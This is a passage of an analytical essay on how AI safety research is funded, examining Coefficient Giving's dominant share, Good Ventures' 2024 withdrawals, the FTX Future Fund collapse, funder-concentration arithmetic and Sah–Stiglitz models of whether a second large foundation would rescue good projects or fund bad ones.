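# Whether several independent grantmakers would spread power and diversify judgement in AI safety funding

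## How money reaches AI safety work, and the question of a second large foundation

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in the field test AI models for dangerous behaviour, study how to train systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and work out rules that governments might adopt. Some work inside AI companies. Many others work at nonprofits, at universities or on their own, and depend on charitable grants, most of which are funded by a handful of very rich donors. These donors seldom choose the projects themselves. They rely on intermediaries, organisations that decide where donors' money goes or advise them on it. The largest by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

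Whether the field needs another organisation of that size has become a practical question because much more money may be coming. Founders and employees of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI hold very valuable shares, and some of them plan to give much of this wealth away once they can sell. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the timing to the two companies' stock market listings. These donors can give through the existing organisation, or they can build or enlarge others.

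### Who can say no

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. To receive any of it, a small research group must first convince a grantmaker, the person who finds, assesses and recommends grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually begins when a grantmaker spots a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. Coefficient Giving only occasionally holds open calls for proposals. If the conversation goes badly, the process normally ends there, and probably nobody more senior hears of the project.

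If it goes well, the grantmaker writes a short note, and a manager or another senior colleague has to agree before serious work starts. The investigation then takes one to three months in a typical case and costs the applicant about 20 hours. At the end the grantmaker sends a longer case to a manager and the senior leadership, who accept or refuse it, often within two weeks. (Certain senior staff also have a small "discretionary" pool that bypasses the standard approvals.)

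Even then, the company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally does not pay the grant itself. It recommends the grant to a legally separate body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity where the donor suggests grants and the charity makes the final legal decision. These bodies can refuse, but they almost never do. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5 per cent of the grants its leadership approved were eventually funded, and that grantees themselves asked for most of the cancellations and delays. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* adds that the most likely obstacles are legal ones, such as sanctions on a country, and that another way to pay can nearly always be found. The formal veto is therefore a compliance check in practice. The 99.5 per cent figure can mislead, though,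 because it excludes projects that a grantmaker passed over earlier, for example after one phone call.

The donors keep a veto over all this. In its early years Open Philanthropy required Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, to sign off on every grant. By March 2017 it had a "50/40/10 rule" that left room for them to disagree with their staff. The two had to understand and support at least half of each grantmaker's portfolio. Up to 40 per cent could go to grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10 per cent could fail both tests. The rule gave staff a good deal of discretion, but the donors can take it back.

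In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop expanding into new causes. In the forum discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz explained that he could not know every grantee but felt responsible for all of them, and that he had disagreed with too many outcomes to keep trusting by default. He wrote, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that his organisation worked on AI safety and yet Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund it. A group in that position might persuade every grantmaker at Open Philanthropy and still get no money. In 2026, however, Moskovitz joined the funders of the first round of Lightcone Commons,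 a grant programme that Habryka had started, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

The grantee can also refuse the money or its conditions, but how useful that option is depends on whether another funder is offering support.

### How much the donor gives up

Other intermediaries act as advisers and leave most of the final decisions to the donor. Longview Philanthropy, for example, serves people who give more than $1 million a year. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, its staff investigate a project in two rounds. If at least two of them think it exceptional, they recommend it in a written report that includes the best case against the grant, and the donor then decides. Open Philanthropy has called this kind of arrangement "project-based" delegation, in which the donor hands over the search for projects but still judges each one. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy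 for a flourishing future*, a client who wants less work can instead pay into one of Longview's own funds, and the staff then choose the individual grants.

All donors to a pooled fund give up that choice. They pay into one account, the fund's managers pick the grants, and a dissatisfied donor can only stop giving. The best-known example in AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small and speculative projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that it made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers, who mostly had other jobs in the field, voted on grants.

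Another, less obvious constraint was that the fund legally belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics caused legal trouble for CEA. The fund's outgoing head wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that, over the years, this meant "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". Most of those grants were allowed, but they took disproportionate time and carried disproportionate risk, which can be enough to stop a grantmaker from looking for them. The managers announced in August 2026 that they would close the fund, and CEA launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new team and about $1 million to start.

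Donors can pool their money without having a committee decide how to spend it. JueYan Zhang has run the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund since September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. It is a multi-donor fund built for speed. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that it has raised over $30 million and committed more than 150 grants.

Manifund, an open platform, lets donors give to "regrantors", individuals who each have a budget of other people's money to grant from. Donors can choose a regrantor but cannot veto the regrantor's grants because, according to Manifund's *Ways to give*, the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. Regrantors publish their reasons, and the platform's staff check only that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission, a process that *Announcing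 Manifund Regrants* expected to take less than two weeks in most cases. The sums are small; *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation has no outside donor to satisfy. It controls the company OpenAI and owns a stake in it that was worth $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the decision-makers as a staff that was still forming in June 2026 and a board above it, where all but one of the directors are also voting members of the company's board. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the "AI resilience" programme, which was then finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation says it wants to support independent testing of AI models, among other things. A group that does such testing and finds something embarrassing about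 OpenAI would have to apply for its next grant to people who also govern OpenAI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a "virtual fund", is one mixed case. Its main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, but it combines several recommenders' valuations through a procedure called the S-process.

### How one organisation came to lead

Coefficient Giving began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in global health. In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz were setting up Good Ventures and wanted advice on how to give well. The two organisations started a joint project, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause. According to an early post on Open Philanthropy's site, GiveWell's researchers assessed opportunities together with Good Ventures, which made the final decisions.

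According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and became independent of GiveWell in 2017. It began making AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when very few other funders took the subject seriously. By the time it last changed its name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

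The organisation's new name is meant to show that it wants to serve many donors. In 2024 it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and more than twice as much in 2025, though both figures cover all causes. Still, Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The founding couple also still have formal power over it. Tuna chairs the board that governs the operating company, and the other members are Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and the chief executive, Alexander Berger (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*). Tuna also sits on GiveWell's board, according to GiveWell's account of the separation (2017).

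The organisation leads mostly because it started early and has long-term funding from one very large fortune, and partly because it lost a rival. The FTX Foundation, funded by wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly looked like a second large funder, but its money disappeared when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* that with FTX "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became "quite fixated" on the topic again after FTX was gone.

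In the same discussion, Habryka put part of the blame on Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to draw in donors beyond Tallinn. Another commenter found the complaint odd, since a programme funded by Open Philanthropy does not add an independent donor. Habryka replied that he had wanted money only for development and running costs, not for the grants. His reply is reasonable, because new donors need a programme to give through and somebody has to pay to build it. But this is one grantee's account of private conversations, and Open Philanthropy also helped other intermediaries get started, including Longview.

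### Two claims inside one question

In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published a summary of more than 25 conversations, most of them with senior managers and researchers who work on catastrophic risks. He reported that funding had become even more concentrated since FTX and that finding new donors looked like a much bigger priority than before. He added in a parenthesis that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could plausibly be worth several times as much as another $1 billion in Open Philanthropy. This was a guess, and he gave no argument for where the extra value would come from. He was also writing when donors had less money than before and good projects lacked funding, which may not be true in the coming years.

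Jack Lewars argued at greater length for more large funders in July 2026. He asked readers to compare a 2027 in which Coefficient Giving is twice as big with one in which there are two Coefficient Givings of the present size, and he preferred the second. He wanted Coefficient Giving to have peers, probably fewer than fifteen, but did not want it to shrink. Lewars advises major donors and manages a fund, so he stands to gain if donors spread their money more widely. He disclosed this and told readers to discount his view accordingly.

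His thought experiment keeps the comparison clean by holding the total amount of money fixed. It also assumes that the second foundation is as skilled as the first from the start. A real one would have to hire and learn, and Lewars accepted that its early grants would probably be worse.

Some of the reasons he gave concern power. A grantee's survival can depend on one grantmaker's decision, and a scandal at one organisation could cut off a whole field's income. His other reasons concern judgement. Every grantmaker has blind spots, and where one funder dominates, everyone else tends to adopt its view of what deserves attention. A second foundation could spread power without diversifying judgement, or the reverse.

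A second large foundation could spread power without diversifying judgement. Suppose it had its own donor and staff but shared all of Coefficient Giving's opinions about AI and about what makes a good project. If a research group published a harsh critique of Coefficient Giving and an irritated grantmaker there let its grant lapse, the second foundation would fund the group, because its staff would think just as well of the research and have no grudge. The group would then be freer to criticise Coefficient Giving. But a researcher with an unfashionable theory, whom Coefficient Giving had turned down on the merits, would be refused by the second foundation for the same reason.

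Without a second foundation, Coefficient Giving's donors could still divide their budget among five grantmakers who disagree about nearly everything, and let each spend a share freely. The researcher with the odd theory would then have a decent chance that one of the five liked it. But the same donors would still control all five budgets, and could withdraw any or all of them the next year. A donor who worries only about concentrated power could therefore fund a near copy of Coefficient Giving, while diversifying judgement alone might not require a second foundation.

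## How concentrated the funding is, and what power that gives

An August 2026 digest of AI safety funders can be used to measure Coefficient Giving's lead. It covers the main funders a group could apply to, including two smaller ones, Macroscopic Ventures (a Swiss nonprofit that also gives to animal welfare) and BlueDot Impact (a training organisation that started making grants in 2026).

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
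|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 2% | no figure | – |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 6 | under 1% |
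| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 1% | no figure | – |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 20 | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 4 | under 1% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving counts only published grants, so the true total may be higher. Longview's expected $350 million assumes that the second half of 2026 will look like the first. The OpenAI Foundation's money will also pay for biosecurity, cybersecurity and work on how AI affects young people, which not every funder would call AI safety. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient Giving gives to BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The figures leave out rich people who give directly.

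The effective number of funders condenses such a table into one figure. Square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Two equal funders give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), which is 2. If one of them has 90 per cent of the money and the other 10 per cent, the result is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because squaring makes small shares almost vanish. (The sum of squares is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how close a market is to monopoly.)

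Eight funders were active in 2025, but funding was as concentrated as if 1.85 equal funders had provided it. This effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared funding shares, which was 0.541. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the funding and accounted for 0.521 of that sum. On the forecasts for 2026, the effective number rises to 2.65, mostly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. A second funder as large as Coefficient Giving would have raised the 2025 number to about 2.8.

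The 2026 number, 2.65, depends heavily on two uncertain entries. Without the OpenAI Foundation, it falls to about 2.1. If Coefficient Giving spends $600 million instead of $1 billion, it rises to about 3.4. If the two funds with no 2026 figure repeat their 2025 spending, it rises only to 2.69.

An older estimate, from Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (first posted in December 2024), put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety funding at more than 50 per cent. That figure is a minimum and counts only one donor's money, whereas the digest counts everything that went through Coefficient Giving. Direct donors could account for much of the remaining gap between the two estimates. If they gave another $150 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would drop from 72 to 57 per cent. The evidence supports a share between half and three quarters,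 but not a much more precise estimate.

### Who could take over a grantee

Funders' shares of a field's total funding can hide how much individual groups depend on one funder. If one of three equally large foundations paid for all the technical research, another for all the policy work and the third for all the training programmes, the effective number of funders would be 3, but each grantee would have only one possible funder.

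It also matters how much of each grantee's budget comes from one donor. Todd reported that even among organisations Good Ventures was willing to fund, a single donor often supplied 80 per cent of the money, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". Lewars proposed testing whether any other funder could supply most of a grantee's budget if the main funder withdrew. He thought that many of Coefficient Giving's grantees would fail this test.

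The test is hard to pass. Take a research group that spends $5 million a year and gets $4 million of it from Coefficient Giving. A new majority funder would have to give more than $2.5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000, so it would have to make a grant more than six times its average size. Manifund would have to spend over 40 per cent of its annual funding on this one group. Longview could probably provide the money if one of its donors agreed. Todd gave Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as a real example of the gap between grant sizes and budgets. It had a budget in the millions and received $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round.

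Other funders might therefore support one group that lost its funding, but they could not support hundreds. The seven other funders active in 2025 gave $154 million in total. To replace Coefficient Giving's $400 million as well as maintaining their own giving, they would have had to give 3.6 times as much. On the 2026 forecasts, they would still have to more than double their giving.

### Power without a threat

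A large funder's most direct power is that a single decision can determine whether a grantee survives. Even without bad intent, a grantmaker may misread a technical proposal or be too busy in the month when a group runs out of money. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, according to the digest, but an applicant depends mainly on the one who handles its case. If the field had several large funders, the group would lose some time after the same mistake and have to apply elsewhere.

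Grantees know this, and some of them adjust before anyone asks them to. Lewars said he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" In the forum discussion of the 2024 withdrawal, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on people around Open Philanthropy, though he said that was not his aim and that he would try to reduce it. Nobody knows how large the effect is, because a group that drops a project in a planning meeting leaves no rejected application behind, and the people who describe the problem publicly are mostly those with a grievance or something to sell. Open Philanthropy's staff have said they are happy to work with people who criticise the organisation harshly, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Habryka replied that he believed this of the staff but much less of Good Ventures,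 whose support a grantee also needs.

A large funder also influences what the field works on. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers usually approach potential grantees first, so their view of the problem determines whom they contact. Students and founders then have a reason to move towards the topics that get funded, and smaller funders that lack the staff to form their own view may fund the same topics.

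Malaria research offers an older example. In February 2008 the New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi complained that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research risked stifling the diversity of scientists' views. He argued that so many leading researchers now depended on the foundation's money that they had formed a "cartel" with an interest in protecting one another's work, and that independent reviewers were getting hard to find. He also thought the foundation was encroaching on the World Health Organization's role in setting policy. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed, saying that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review.

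Kochi's point about reviewers applies to AI safety, even though he was defending his own agency's influence and the foundation had brought a great deal of new money to a neglected disease. A funder that wants a second opinion on a proposal will usually ask an expert in the field, and if that expert depends on the same funder's grants, the opinion is less independent than it looks. More outside review fixes this only if the reviewers have other sources of income.

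### Good Ventures leaves several areas

When Good Ventures announced its withdrawal in June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* explained that the foundation had expanded quickly without planning for the time and energy its leaders would need to engage with each new area. The expansion had "stretched us too thin", a reason that had little to do with the grantees' work. The foundation kept all its main programmes and left less than 10 per cent of any one of them. It took responsibility for the decision, apologised to the grantees, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded, some of which it hoped other donors would take on.

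Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas, so outsiders had to piece one together. Todd grouped them into his own categories, which included many Republican-leaning think tanks, high school outreach, and the "rationality community", a movement devoted to clearer reasoning whose main forum is LessWrong. He also listed what he called "post-alignment" causes, such as whether AI systems could have feelings that matter morally.

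In the forum discussion, Moskovitz described burdens of grantmaking that money could not offset. A grant he made in 2019 went to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People in the city blamed Moskovitz, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. He also feared that research on digital minds would lead the public to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He disliked the phrase "PR risk" because his concerns also included energy, attention, stress and political influence.

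Habryka gave a harsher account in a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which its hosts called one-sided. He claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that projects then had to be *obviously* safe for his reputation. He also said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. An outsider can't really tell the two accounts apart, since a busy donor who fears bad publicity will naturally find controversial grants the most tiring. The difference matters to a grantee mainly because it can answer doubts about its work by improving the work, but can do little about the donor's fatigue.

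The change was small for Good Ventures but large for the affected groups. Todd guessed that organisations in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. As a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, he estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others, so a group had to promise perhaps twice as much good per dollar to get the same grant. The fund responded by giving out over $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but Todd still saw gaps it could not fill.

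Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, lost its support in two steps. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, staff recommended $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The following year, Good Ventures ruled out further support for the rest. Lightcone says in its fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. If the grantee's account is right, the later loss was not based on a judgement of LessWrong's merits.

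The aftermath was a small natural experiment on Lewars's test, though mostly outside AI safety. Good Ventures had also left wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and Wild Animal Initiative was losing the source of about half its budget, according to its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. The Navigation Fund, a foundation built on Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency wealth, then made a non-binding commitment to support the farm animal programme's recurring grantees through 2026. It also covered the gap at the Shrimp Welfare Project, which had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80 to 90 per cent of its money, according to the project's answer to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

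Other grantees had less success replacing their funding. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had raised only short-term replacement money for its work on digital minds, and the head of Leaf, a programme for high school students, knew of no funder who had stepped in. Grantees managed to replace their funding where another rich donor already cared about their subject.

The withdrawal from AI policy work on the political right is harder to judge. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that Good Ventures was the wrong funder for some of this work, though the boundaries were fuzzy. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff said that they sent such projects to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka suspected that the staff rarely met the people who could have written those proposals, partly because of the funders' own choices. Both accounts could be true, because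 few people will found an organisation in an area that the largest donor avoids.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had relaxed some of its exclusions. It would again consider research on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy work case by case. By then some groups had spent more than a year finding other funding or cutting back.

### The FTX Future Fund

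A funder can also fail outright. The FTX Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's programme for improving humanity's long-term prospects, launched in late February 2022. By the middle of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth about $20 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). More than 100 regrantors had their own budgets, and they found the people and projects that received over half of the grants.

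In November the exchange collapsed. The fund's whole team resigned in an open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many committed grants. An unnamed source put the unpaid grants at about $90 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that one doctoral student had to leave a programme in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge because the money never came.

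Grantees who had already been paid faced the risk of having to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made within 90 days before the filing. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients to send the money back by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes one American grantee who was trying to return more than $150,000 and believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. The forum post *FTX examiner report* relays that FTX, while bankrupt, collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund.

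Lightcone was hit particularly hard. FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively, and it ended up returning about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spending another 15 per cent on lawyers. Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, helped to pay for the settlement, but partly as an advance: he would halve his future donations to Lightcone until the withheld half totalled $1.29 million. FTX's failure therefore also reduced Lightcone's future support from Tallinn. Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone too, so it had lost two of its three big funders and, by its own rough estimate, had about a sixth of its 2022 funding left. During 2023 it cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million.

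A group with several funders can still fare badly when one fails, if it has expanded to the point of needing money from all of them. The Future Fund made the field less concentrated for a few months, but some of the people who relied on it would have been better off if it had never existed. Its collapse would have hurt more without Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a larger funder that invited applications from the Future Fund's grantees and helped some of them. If Coefficient Giving failed today, there would be no other funder of its size to help its grantees.

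A little arithmetic shows what splitting the money does to this risk. Suppose any large foundation has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year. With one foundation, the field has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. With two equal foundations that fail independently, the chance that at least one fails nearly doubles, to about 4 per cent, but that costs only half the money. The chance of losing both is 0.04 per cent. The average loss stays the same, and the total disasters become very rare. (Two foundations that hold shares in the same AI company would not fail independently.)

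### How large a second funder has to be

A hypothetical small research group spends $2 million a year. Small donors provide $400,000 and the main funder pays the rest. The group could survive on $1 million with half its staff, but would have to close on less. A second funder then takes over part of the main funder's contribution.

| Second funder gives | Main funder gives | Left if the main funder leaves | Result |
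|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | closes |
| $0.3 million | $1.3 million | $0.7 million | closes |
| $0.6 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | survives at half size |
| $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $1.4 million | loses 30% of its budget |

A second funder that gives $300,000 makes the group's accounts look more diverse, but the group would still not survive losing the first funder. To survive that loss, it needs at least $600,000 from the second funder, which is the smallest workable budget minus the small donors' money. If the second funder gives more than $1 million, the group could not survive losing that funder either. In this example, the safe range for the second funder's share is between 30 and 50 per cent of the budget.

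A group that can survive losing its main funder may still hesitate to offend it. Suppose the group plans to publish a report that its main funder's grantmaker will hate. With $600,000 from the second funder, the group could lose its main grant without closing, but the director would still have to dismiss half the staff, and most directors would think hard before publishing. The group would be in a much better position if the second funder promised to raise its grant to $1.2 million after a break, because the group would then keep $1.6 million of its $2 million. Only a funder with money to spare can make that promise, but the promise protects the group even in years when it isn't used.

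Savings also give the group more time to find new funding. With $800,000 in the bank and no second funder, it could keep its full staff for six months after the main grant stopped. With the second funder's $600,000 grant as well, it could keep them for almost ten months, and the extra time could be enough for another serious funding application.

The size a second foundation needs depends on which of these dangers it is meant to cover. One group in this position needs $600,000 a year. Insuring against a withdrawal from a few areas would take perhaps tens of millions of dollars and a willingness to fund those areas. Protecting against the loss of Coefficient Giving would cost far more. If all its 2025 grantees relied on it for 80 per cent of their income, its $400 million would imply combined budgets of $500 million. Keeping every group alive at half size would take $250 million, of which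 other donors already supply $100 million. The second foundation would have to give those groups the remaining $150 million a year, about as much as all the other funders in the table gave to everyone in 2025. This estimate is probably too high, since many grantees rely on Coefficient Giving for less than 80 per cent of their income.

### What donors owe the field

None of this means that Tuna and Moskovitz have done anything wrong, since they may give their own money to the causes they believe in. A group that loses a grant can still publish, recruit and ask others for support, so "suppression" is too strong a word for a refusal. Much of the field would not exist without these donors, so it is a little odd to describe their generosity mainly as a source of danger.

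Still, a refusal matters more when the funder controls more of the money. A founder turned down by a funder with 70 per cent of the money may have to look for another job, while a refusal from one with 5 per cent is just one opinion. Moskovitz made a similar point about himself, writing that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources". He said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board if it had other major donors. He wanted control over his own grants, and did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

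His complaint also suggests that a second funder could help by sharing the blame for funding decisions, a benefit the budget example leaves out. A sole funder is blamed both for what it supports and for what it doesn't, and this made Good Ventures more cautious. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argued in 2024 that more donors would stabilise the field partly by reducing the blame that falls on Good Ventures. Good Ventures might then make some controversial grants that it now avoids.

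Coefficient Giving has been asking other funders to join it for some time. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) explains that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, which freed the staff to help other donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the reasons for seeking more donors, and estimates that they can find grants 2-5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It considers the field short of money, with about a twentieth of what philanthropists spend on climate change. It also says that some good projects fall outside what Good Ventures will support, and that policy groups often need money from a particular kind of donor. For example, a conservative think tank gains credibility from conservative funders, and a group that works on European law gains it from European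 ones.

The organisation also admits to blind spots, and says it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. In 2025 it was still catching up, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work. That fund is much smaller and has one person in charge, but it acted sooner on this than the organisation with most of the money.

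The organisation that published this list is probably not trying to keep its dominance, but it is also inviting these donors to take its advice. It already advises more than 20 people who give significant sums to AI safety. A new donor who follows that advice gives grantees another source of income, which could keep them running if Good Ventures withdrew, but the same grantmakers would still be choosing many of the projects.

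Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere lets Good Ventures give one more dollar. If the limit is one third, each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give only 50 cents more. Even a modest second funder can therefore increase a grantee's budget by more than it gives, provided that the limit was what kept Good Ventures from giving more.

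## What a second decision-maker changes: good projects rescued and bad ones funded

A second foundation would give another chance to every applicant that Coefficient Giving turns down, including the ones it was right to turn down. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out when such second chances do more good than harm. They assumed that judges sometimes make mistakes, and compared a "polyarchy", where any one judge can approve a project, with a "hierarchy", where a project has to get past one judge and then another.

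Coefficient Giving is internally a hierarchy, since a grantmaker and then more senior people must all approve a grant. Two separate foundations would be a polyarchy made of two hierarchies. Treating each foundation as a single judge makes the arithmetic easier.

Suppose each of two funders accepts 60 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can fund a project alone, a good project goes unfunded only when both reject it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, so 84 per cent of good projects get money. Both funders reject a bad project 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, so 36 per cent of bad projects get money too. If both funders have to agree, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of good projects and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of bad ones get money.

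| | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60% | 20% |
| Two funders, either can fund | 84% | 36% |
| Two funders, both must agree | 36% | 4% |

Which rule is better depends on how many of the applications are good and how much damage the bad ones do. If half of 100 applications are good, one funder might support 30 good projects and 10 bad ones. A second funder reviewing the 60 rejects might then add 12 good projects and 8 bad ones. At these rates of approval, if a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good, the second funder is worth having when more than 40 per cent of applications are good. If a bad project does a third as much harm, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent. Most failed safety projects probably waste some money and a few people's time, so a second funder seems worthwhile for ordinary grants.

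The second round of assessment takes time, though. In the example, the second funder investigates five applications for every good project it rescues. Coefficient Giving's process typically takes each applicant 20 hours, so at that rate a rescue could take 100 hours of applicants' time, plus the grantmakers' time. The true figure would be lower, because many applications would end after one phone call. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the model in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* to weigh the gain from extra evaluations against their cost.

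### If the total budget stays the same

In this example two funders pay for 60 projects where one paid for 40. Lewars's thought experiment splits a fixed sum between two foundations, so they couldn't fund the extra projects and both would have to become stricter. An earlier discussion version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), covers this case. If two systems have to choose the same number of projects, the better system is the one that gives good projects a higher chance of being chosen.

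The size of the gain depends on how the funders' errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, each funder has to cut its acceptance rates to just under 40 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones to keep the total at 40 grants. Together they then fund about 32 good projects and 8 bad ones, a small improvement on the 30 and 10 that a single funder would support. A single foundation could get about the same result by requiring two of its staff to agree on every grant and setting a slightly lower bar for each of them. With a fixed budget, most of the gain comes from assessing each project twice, and one organisation could do both assessments if the two people's mistakes were unrelated.

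Funders also have a reason to be stricter even when they have plenty of money. In the example, half of the new applications are good, but only a third of those that another funder has already rejected. A funder that can't tell which applications have been rejected elsewhere has to be more careful with all of them. Sah and Stiglitz show that judges in a polyarchy should therefore set a higher bar than judges in a hierarchy, who know that someone else will check their work.

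With fixed acceptance rates, the either-can-fund rule does relatively worse as the share of good projects falls. But in the one example that Sah and Stiglitz solve fully, where judges choose their own bars, it does better than the both-must-agree rule whenever fewer than half of the projects are good. Strict judges reject most bad projects, and the second chance saves some of the good ones they wrongly rejected. The example assumes that a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, so it shows that the ranking can flip but is little guide to the share of good projects at which it would.

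A foundation can avoid some of this caution by asking applicants which other funders have rejected them, so that it knows which projects to examine more closely. However, a foundation that gives weight to another funder's rejection is no longer judging independently.

### Two funders with the same blind spot

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that the judges' mistakes were unrelated. Two foundations that care about the same problem, read the same papers and know the same people will often make the same mistakes, so the second is less likely to fund a good project that the first rejected.

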